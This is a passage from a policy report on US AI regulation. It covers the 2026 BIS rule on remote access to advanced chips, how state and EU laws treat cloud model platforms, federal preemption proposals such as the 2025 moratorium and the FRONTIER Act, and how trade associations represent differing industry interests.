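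The US government has since used export controls to revisit the question of who rents American computing power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

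Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could also rent computing power. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to these subsidiaries, even outside China. The guidance concerned the chips themselves, so it did not stop the subsidiaries from renting.

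Congress tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, eeNews Europe reports, but it was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for almost twenty years has assumed that renting out computing power is not an export. By contrast, the think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

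BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bill's Senate sponsors had said BIS lacked authority to require a licence for remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The rule avoids the need for that authority by regulating the chips themselves. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

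Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller rentals than the 2024 proposals targeted.

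Suppose a Japanese data-centre company orders 5,000 of these chips and tells the seller that it will rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The sale needs a licence. It would still need one if the company split the 1,000 chips between two sites networked to work as one, because the rule counts linked data centres together. If the company buys the chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to the Chinese firm instead, that change can also need a licence.

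The rule has less direct power over chips already installed. Data centres that were above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but less so to one that plans to close. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it may not reach an American company that installs chips in the United States and rents them to Chinese customers over the internet. The bill in Congress could still affect those rentals.

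This design avoids two of the industry's objections from 2024. A provider has to know who ultimately owns a customer and how much computing power the customer uses, but not what the customer is running. Foreign data centres that use controlled chips face the same restriction as American ones, so a Chinese customer gains little by moving between them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so rules that covered only American cloud companies might not have applied to it.

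American cloud companies may even gain from another part of the rule. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has American headquarters and qualifies for an exclusion. AWS could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. BIS says it added the five countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The exclusion raises rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described, but that does not show that any cloud company asked for it. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

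The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration and stopped enforcing in May 2025. Customer checks remain in another BIS measure, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026. Its conditions for selling certain chips to China, as listed in the Federal Register, include "rigorous" customer checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. In 2024, American cloud companies resisted having to make such checks themselves.

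### Whether a model platform counts as a developer

None of these rules sets out a cloud company's duties when its platform offers another firm's model. BSA's scheme of developers, integrators and deployers has no separate category for such a platform either. BSA compares its scheme to privacy law, which distinguishes controllers, the companies that decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. A model platform looks most like a processor, but privacy law gives processors their own duties, while the AI laws mostly leave platforms out.

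The answer depends on what the cloud company does in each case. The table gives the most likely reading of three laws. Colorado's law does not take effect until January 2027, so no court has applied it.

| What the cloud company does | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents computing power to a model's developer | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Offers another firm's general-purpose model under that firm's name | Outside | Outside | Probably neither provider nor distributor |
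| Advertises that model for screening job applicants | Possibly a developer | Outside | Unclear |
| Sells the vendor's finished hiring tool in its online marketplace | Probably a developer | Outside | Probably a distributor |
| Offers a model it trained itself | Outside, unless it intends or markets the model for such decisions | Frontier developer if above 10^26 operations | Provider |

In the Denver example, the platform sells no decision software, so Colorado's law most likely doesn't cover it. If the cloud company also sells the finished tool in its marketplace, it "otherwise offers" technology that influences a consequential decision, and the rejected applicant could try to sue it alongside the vendor and the retailer. The court would still divide damages by fault, and a marketplace that only listed the tool might owe very little.

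California's SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trained a model, so Google has duties for a Gemini model above the law's threshold but not for a Claude model it offers on Vertex.

Under European law, a distributor makes an AI system available without being its provider or importer. A model on a platform is not yet a system, so offering one does not make a cloud company a distributor. But a finished hiring tool is a system, so a marketplace that sold one in Europe would probably have to check that the vendor had completed the required paperwork. A cloud company that commissioned a model from another firm and sold it under its own brand would be the model's provider.

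Contracts fill some of the gap. Under its usage policy and its review terms for AWS, Anthropic writes the rules, AWS helps enforce them, and the vendor promises to follow them. A vendor that breaks them may lose access to the model. The rejected applicant gets nothing from this arrangement and may never learn of it.

Colorado's exclusion for companies that do not know their component is in a decision product may also give platforms a reason to avoid checking how customers use their services. A cloud company that reads prompts to catch hackers might come across thousands of scored job applications, and could then have more trouble claiming it did not know. The exclusion may never matter to a platform that falls outside the definition anyway, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to review prompts only for security.

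Legislators have rarely tried to regulate model platforms, so cloud companies have had little reason to state a position. The prediction that they would oppose being held responsible for other firms' models is therefore mostly untested.

### Landlords, competitors and shareholders

Cloud companies' interests are hard to predict because they deal with frontier developers in several ways at once. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, sell access to its models, train competing models and own part of the company. Amazon said in November 2024 that it would bring its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. Microsoft said it owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure.

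A cloud company that owns part of a developer has some reason to protect it from costly rules, but more reason to protect itself. Suppose legislators could require $10 million of testing from either a cloud company or a developer in which it owns 27%. The cloud company would lose the full $10 million if the rule applied to it, but only about $2.7 million, through its shares, if the rule applied to the developer. It should therefore prefer that the rule apply to the developer, unless the developer can pass the cost on to it.

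A rule that delayed a developer's training run by a few months could cost its cloud provider hundreds of millions of dollars in lost rental income, far more than any paperwork would. Cloud companies therefore have reason to join developers in opposing strict limits on training, even when the limits apply only to their customers.

Customer checks affect frontier developers differently depending on whether they rent or own their computing power. Under SB 1047's cluster duties, Anthropic might have had to explain the business purpose of a training run to Amazon or Google, which compete with it. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so it would not have had to explain its runs to another company. Developers that rent therefore had a reason to dislike these checks that was unrelated to price, which the earlier prediction about cloud rules overlooked. A contract could bar a cloud company's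 sales and research staff from seeing the information, but the developer would have to trust its competitor to comply.

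## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety or on AI in hiring, so American companies answer mainly to the states on both subjects. Many technology companies have asked Congress to preempt state law, but they disagree about how much of it, because a clause that relieves one company in the supply chain may not help another.

### Floors, ceilings and scope

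Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a whole subject. When it does, it normally sets a national rule instead, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, two examples from Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to report safety incidents within seven days. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours, and California usually allows 15 days. Under a federal floor, developers would still have 72 hours in Illinois but would have to meet the seven-day deadline in California. Under a ceiling, they would have seven days in both states.

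Which laws the clause preempts matters just as much. Suppose each of the three state safety laws costs the frontier developer in the Denver example $2 million a year, and a single federal law would cost it $3 million. A federal ceiling on safety rules for AI models would then cut its annual costs from $6 million to $3 million. If the hiring-software vendor spends $50,000 a year on each of 12 states' rules about automated decisions, the same clause would leave its $600,000 annual cost unchanged. The retailer would remain under every state law on the use of hiring software. To help the vendor and the retailer, Congress would have to preempt state laws on how people use AI, which include civil rights and consumer protection laws with many more defenders.

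### The 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited public comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Obsolete quotes several of them. OpenAI asked for preemption and a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google wanted preemption and a national framework for frontier models that focused on national security. Meta asked the government to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda".

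Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted a federal law to preempt state restrictions on model development. TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" of rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

Most of these requests were about models. The a16z and TechNet requests would have protected frontier developers from another bill like SB 1047 but left the Denver vendor and retailer subject to Colorado's 2024 act. Meta's wording was broader, since a law on hiring software could conflict with a "pro-innovation agenda" as easily as a law on models. OpenAI's request was the most one-sided, because it would have replaced binding state duties with a voluntary framework.

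Microsoft and Anthropic had both stayed silent, but a few months later a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was promoting a ban on state AI laws, according to a Financial Times report that Obsolete cites. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban.

### The moratorium

A budget bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025 would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting any federal rules to replace theirs. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, became one of the ban's main supporters, although he had told a conference that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

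Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if each provision affects the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new grants for broadband networks. A state that took any of the new money and then regulated AI would also have risked its share of a $42.5 billion fund. This put far more pressure on some states than on others. Montana's expected share of that fund equalled 22% of its state budget, and New York's equalled 0.3%.

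OpenAI's Chris Lehane posted in support of preemption while the Senate was considering the bill. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still thought some regulation was necessary but that a patchwork of state rules would "probably be a real mess". Amodei sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that without a plan for federal rules, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

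One technology lobbyist told Obsolete that a16z had pushed the idea and that larger companies were afraid of looking greedy, although "they all wanted it". The lobbyist was anonymous and opposed the moratorium, and Amodei's article is good evidence that not all of them wanted it. The larger companies may well have let a16z make a request they preferred not to make themselves, but an anonymous quotation is not enough to establish that.

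The moratorium would have helped vendors and employers more than any other federal proposal, because it covered laws on the use of AI. That breadth also drew opposition. A group of 40 state attorneys general warned that it would cancel protections against sexual deepfakes, automated phone scams and discriminatory rent-setting software. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that it would probably displace. Some conservatives objected on states' rights grounds, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the child-safety laws he had signed.

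A late amendment cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, but only if they imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition would have given companies a reason to challenge such laws in court. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### The executive order

A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so President Trump used lawsuits and federal money against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order he signed on 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify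 the onerous laws, according to Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy*.

The order could reach laws on the use of AI, unlike a clause limited to model development. Vendors and employers stood to benefit when the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, a frontier developer, against Colorado's 2024 act. But a lawsuit can take years, and a company cannot safely ignore a state law just because the Justice Department opposes it.

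The administration also put political pressure on state legislators. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, sponsored a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then won a state Senate seat by defeating the incumbent.

### Narrow and broad requests to Congress

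In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (21 January 2026), Craig Albright, the group's head of US government relations, proposed a narrower form of preemption. He wrote that when Congress adopts a national approach to a particular AI issue, that approach should displace state laws on the same issue. States could still protect consumers, fight fraud and improve workplace protections. He gave frontier safety as an example of an issue ready for action. Congress could require safety frameworks and some disclosure, much as California and New York do. It could also create a voluntary disclosure standard and exempt companies that met it from state transparency duties.

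This proposal is surprising from an association of business software companies, because it would give frontier developers a single national rule while leaving Workday and other vendors under state laws on hiring. If Congress had passed the impact assessment law that BSA requested in 2023, the same principle would have displaced Colorado's act, but Albright did not repeat that request.

Albright's explanation is that targeted preemption would make bipartisan agreement easier, which is plausible after a 99 to 1 defeat. BSA may also have seen a frontier law as a precedent, since once Congress accepts preemption on one issue, vendors can ask for it on hiring too. Even if BSA had both motives, members that train models could also have influenced its position.

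A week later, other organisations asked for preemption to come first. The *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), published by the free-market think tank R Street, called on Congress to displace certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting national framework. A temporary ban is easier to defend than a ten-year one, but it has the weakness Amodei identified. Once states cannot act, companies that like the pause have little reason to help Congress finish the framework.

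The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said the framework emphasized the urgency of American leadership in AI, and that an overly restrictive approach might lead to legal challenges.

OpenAI took a different approach in its June blueprint, one that Lehane called "reverse federalism" when he explained it in July. States would pass similar laws until together they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Lehane accepted that state laws would not all be identical, and encouraged states to experiment in other areas, including youth protection, electricity and AI education.

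OpenAI had moved a long way from the "purely voluntary" framework it had asked for sixteen months earlier, but it still wanted uniformity. If every state copied Illinois, OpenAI would have one set of duties without a vote in Congress, and a state that wanted to add to them would have to explain why. The vendor would gain nothing, because reverse federalism as Lehane describes it concerns frontier safety.

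### How much does a patchwork cost?

Most of these requests are based on the argument that differing state laws waste money and slow the adoption of AI. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

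The word "save" is misleading, since 94% of the total is money the government would collect from a larger economy. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or a little under 1% of the economy's likely output over the decade. Preemption would have to cause all of that growth by itself. If it caused half as much, the extra revenue would be about $280 billion.

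The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), most enacted state AI laws either have little substance, such as those that set up study committees, or place no mandates on companies that develop or deploy AI. A fair measure of the burden on companies would count only laws that change what a company has to do.

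The estimate is also weak support for the bills now before Congress. Faster adoption would have to come from hospitals, banks, employers and other businesses that decide to use AI. Any state laws that discourage them are mostly those on hiring, lending and medical care. A federal law that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk would leave those laws in place, so it could deliver only a small part of the $600 billion, if any.

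Supporters of state authority also question whether the laws conflict. Obsolete asked advocates of the moratorium to name two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but named no contradictory duties. Colorado's 2024 act, which required companies to keep hiring data, seems to conflict with California's privacy law, which lets people ask for their data to be deleted. But the California law allows companies to keep data that another law requires them to keep.

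Companies can often comply with several laws by following the strictest one. A frontier developer that sends every incident report within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. This works less well for the Denver vendor because states use different tests for which software they cover. Colorado's new law applies if software "materially influences" a decision, while California's privacy rules apply if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The vendor could treat every customer as covered by both, but its customers would then send notices and run appeals that no law in their own state requires. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore strongest for vendors and employers, but the leading congressional proposals since 2025 have offered them very little.

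A second argument for state authority is that Congress may never act. California's Scott Wiener told Obsolete that businesses warned of a patchwork of state laws before his state passed its 2018 privacy law, and that six years later Congress had still not passed a national one. He complained that companies that tell legislators to leave a subject to Congress "are the same corporate actors that are making it impossible for Congress." His charge is unfair to companies that support a specific federal bill, but it is a good reason to ask any company that wants preemption which federal duties it would accept.

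Industry's best reply concerns national security. Albright argues that the federal government is usually better placed to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI makes a similar case for federal testing. This argument is persuasive for tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, but much less so for duties to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers, which state officials can enforce without classified information.

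Companies have meanwhile kept fighting state bills one by one. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the leading frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum.

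In return, the draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how AI is deployed and used, and would have kept their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

Lehane called the draft a productive step with many provisions worthy of support. A safety group opposed it, telling Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

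The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. The first claim is accurate, but the second goes too far, since the draft contained new federal duties and preserved general civil rights and consumer laws. It might still have preempted a state law that protected children by regulating how companies build a model.

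In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The consumer group Public Knowledge warned that the preemption clause would stop states from adopting even light rules on transparency and evaluation.

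### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause and introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Its first six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, promised a uniform national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

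The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register with the government |
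| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test covers companies that California's revenue test misses. A start-up that took in $200 million in revenue over three years while spending $1 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill, but would fall below California's threshold of $500 million a year.

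The bill also holds companies to a higher standard than the state laws do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not comply merely by keeping modest promises. For the largest companies, the verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that.

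Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only after a new finding. Companies that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

In exchange, frontier developers would get a valuable limit on federal power. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press recounts that in June, White House officials told WIRED they would let Anthropic re-release some models only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails. Under the bill, a demand based on such a risk would need written findings, a time limit and a way to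 challenge it in court.

### What the bill takes from the states

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" cannot be meant to exempt existing laws, though it might confuse a court. State attorneys general could still receive reports and enforce the federal duties if they opted in.

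The Denver vendor might well count as an AI developer under Section 9, which includes anyone who builds or trains a model and excludes only companies that solely deploy one. That would help neither the vendor nor the retailer. The vendor's duties under Colorado law concern discrimination in hiring, which is not one of the three areas, and the bill expressly preserves state civil rights laws on the use of AI.

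The clause may leave states more room than its sponsors intended. If a state revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, it could argue that the clause doesn't apply because a shutdown switch is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would answer that the federal power to suspend models leaves no room for a state version. If the state won, the clause might block a duty to publish a plan but allow the heaviest duty any of these bills has contained.

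The new clause was harsher on states than the June draft in two other respects. It dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent. Section 9 would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, but the federal ones would not bind anyone until March 2028. Illinois's yearly audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin.

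### Who supported the bill

On 28 July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quoted people from nine organisations:

- the Institute for Law & AI
- Fathom
- the Alliance for a Better Future
- Secure AI Now
- the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)
- Encode AI
- the Carnegie Endowment
- the Foundation for American Innovation
- the Canary Institute for AI Policy

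None of those quoted is an AI company, a trade association or an organisation that speaks for employers, hospitals, banks or schools. Trahan's office chose the quotations, so a company's absence does not mean it opposed the bill. The list does show that by July policy and safety groups were making most of the public case for a federal framework, and some of them had criticised the same sponsors' draft seven weeks earlier.

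The clearest example was Bullock, who had judged the draft harmful on balance but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Public Knowledge also changed sides after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Fathom's chief executive wanted a competitive market of independent verifiers, which the bill would help create.

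Most of the praise came with reservations. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, and Encode AI said important issues remained. ARI, another safety group, was less favorable in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The Senate draft and the November revision

Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, and their draft would also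 have overridden state AI laws.

This trade required more of a frontier developer than the House bill did, because a company could follow its published framework and still breach its duty of care. The trade's value to the developer would depend on which state laws Congress overrode.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that makes the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force. Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full text would follow.

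In the illustration above, a ceiling saved the frontier developer $3 million a year. If Illinois's law were stricter than the federal one and survived, the developer would pay $3 million to comply with the federal law and $2 million to comply with Illinois's, so it would save only $1 million. If all three state laws survived, it would pay $9 million, which is more than it pays now.

Deciding which law is "more protective" may be difficult. The July version of the federal bill has stricter penalties than Illinois law, allowing fines of up to $1 million for every day a violation continues, while Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. But a state might require more frequent reports or protect more employees. The final text will need to specify whether courts compare whole laws or one duty at a time.

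The same day, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a rival proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, whose state's frontier bill had just failed under White House pressure, wanted to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

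The table compares the main congressional proposals.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Effect on Colorado's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most regulation of AI | Ten years, later cut to five | Blocked, if Colorado took the new money |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically on model development | Three years | Mostly untouched |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Disclosure, audit and incident rules on catastrophic risk | No end date | Untouched |
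| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Rules in those areas that protect less than the federal law | Text not yet published | Probably untouched |
| SAFE AI Act outline | No stricter state laws | Text not yet published | Probably untouched |

Democrats will control the House when the 120th Congress begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Democratic control should help those who want a federal floor, since Trahan will be in the majority and will no longer have to win over Republican leaders to get a vote. She would still need the Senate to pass the bill and the president, who has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, to sign it.

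Companies that supported federal legislation in 2026 now face a harder choice about whether to keep supporting it. They could defend the July ceiling as a fair exchange because it replaced state duties with federal ones that were often heavier. A floor adds the federal duties but leaves stricter state laws in place. If a frontier developer still supports the bill on those terms, that would be better evidence that its support is sincere than any comment it filed in 2025. A developer that drops its support could fairly say that it had always asked for a single standard, but it would also confirm that relief from state laws was a large part of what it wanted.

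## Trade associations, coalitions and campaign money

TechNet opposed California's SB 53 in 2025, while its member Anthropic endorsed the bill. BSA also opposed it, and its member OpenAI took no public position. Associations write many of the letters that legislators receive on AI, so it helps to know who belongs to them and how closely their positions match those of individual members.

### Who belongs to which association

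The Business Software Alliance's May 2026 letter to Colorado lists 44 members. Almost all sell software or services to other businesses, but the list includes OpenAI as well as Workday. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta are not on it.

TechNet's membership is more mixed. In June 2025 Obsolete named OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic as members and noted that Microsoft was not one. TechNet has also announced that the cloud company CoreWeave, the model developer Cohere, the shopping platform Shopify and the College Board, which runs the SAT, have joined. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar.

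The table gives examples from each part of the supply chain. A dash means that no example stands out. Some TechNet members may have left since 2025.

| Association | Trains general-purpose models | Enterprise vendors | Cloud companies | Mainly uses other firms' AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere | Workday, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP | Microsoft, Oracle, IBM | – |
| TechNet | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere | Box, Intuit, Shopify | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | College Board |
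| CCIA | Google, Amazon, Meta | – | Amazon, Google | EchoStar |

Three other associations are harder to classify. The US Chamber of Commerce has members in almost every industry and does not publish a full list of them. The Software and Information Industry Association represents software, data and education-technology companies. The American Innovators Network represents start-ups, which may train small models, build on large ones, or both.

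Many companies belong to more than one group. OpenAI, Cohere, Shopify and Box are in both BSA and TechNet, and Cloudflare belongs to CCIA and to BSA's branches in Europe and Asia. So five association letters against a bill may represent fewer than five separate interests.

### When members disagree

Associations seldom explain in public how they settle arguments among their members, and the outcome can surprise outsiders. Suppose a bill would make frontier developers give more documentation to companies that build on their models. Suppose also that, of BSA's 44 members, 41 vendors would each gain $50,000 a year and three companies that train models would each lose $2 million. If every member had one vote, BSA would support the bill by 41 to 3. But the vendors' combined gain is $2.05 million and the developers' combined loss is $6 million, so the three would fight much harder, and they could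 threaten to leave and stop paying dues. An association that wants to keep everyone might say nothing, or ask for something both groups can accept, such as narrower definitions.

This could explain why BSA opposed SB 53, which required almost nothing of most of its members, and why it named the topics it cared about in the federal frontier draft without saying what it wanted done about them. BSA's members have less to disagree about on liability, because Colorado's rule threatens Workday directly and could sometimes apply to OpenAI too, and BSA's letters are bluntest on that subject. In its Colorado letter, BSA offers the view of "the enterprise software sector", which describes Workday much better than OpenAI.

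Some disagreements among members are too wide for a trade association to cover with vague wording. In 2025 a representative of one AI company told Politico that the industry was split between those who wanted no state regulation and those "more comfortable with some regulation", according to Obsolete. That year TechNet asked for a moratorium on state frontier laws, which its member Anthropic had not requested, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the broader moratorium before Congress. In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the audit law that TechNet criticised.

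A member that loses such an argument has little reason to resign. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* promises lobbying in all 50 states, which Anthropic may still find useful on the many subjects where it agrees with Google and Amazon. Anthropic can publish its own letter on subjects where it disagrees with them.

Companies mostly speak in their own names when they support a bill, or when it would affect them more than their competitors. Workday endorsed AB 2930 itself, and AWS wrote its own comment on identity checks for cloud customers. Google and Meta left public opposition to more recent frontier bills mainly to associations. They have a reason to, since a company gets worse press for opposing a safety bill itself than for letting a trade group object. But Google and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047 openly in 2024.

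Technology companies also fund advocacy groups and think tanks that take positions on regulation. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told reporters in 2025 that it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium. The idea of a moratorium appears to come from a 2024 blog post for R Street, a think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. This does not prove that the companies ordered the advertisements or the blog post, and R Street would probably favour light regulation without their money. But a legislator who heard from a company, its trade association and a think tank it helps fund may not have heard three independent opinions.

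### Who speaks for the users

End deployers have many associations, but most treat AI as a side issue. The Colorado Hospital Association and the Colorado Association of School Executives supported their state's 2026 law. In California, life insurers opposed AB 2930, and retailers and grocers opposed its predecessor. Banks and manufacturers have been less visible in these state disputes, although AB 1018's exemption for financial companies suggests that someone requested it. Workday circulated a model bill, but no association of end deployers seems to have done the same.

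Human resources officers have been more explicit about what they want from vendors. The CHRO Association's *AI in the Workplace*, written in late 2025, warns employers that they may be liable for faulty software even if they have little control over how it works. It advises them to question vendors closely, audit their tools regularly and seek indemnity agreements with developers. Employers have an interest in shifting liability to vendors, who try to pass it to their customers. Colorado's limits on indemnity clauses will make the indemnity advice less useful there from January 2027.

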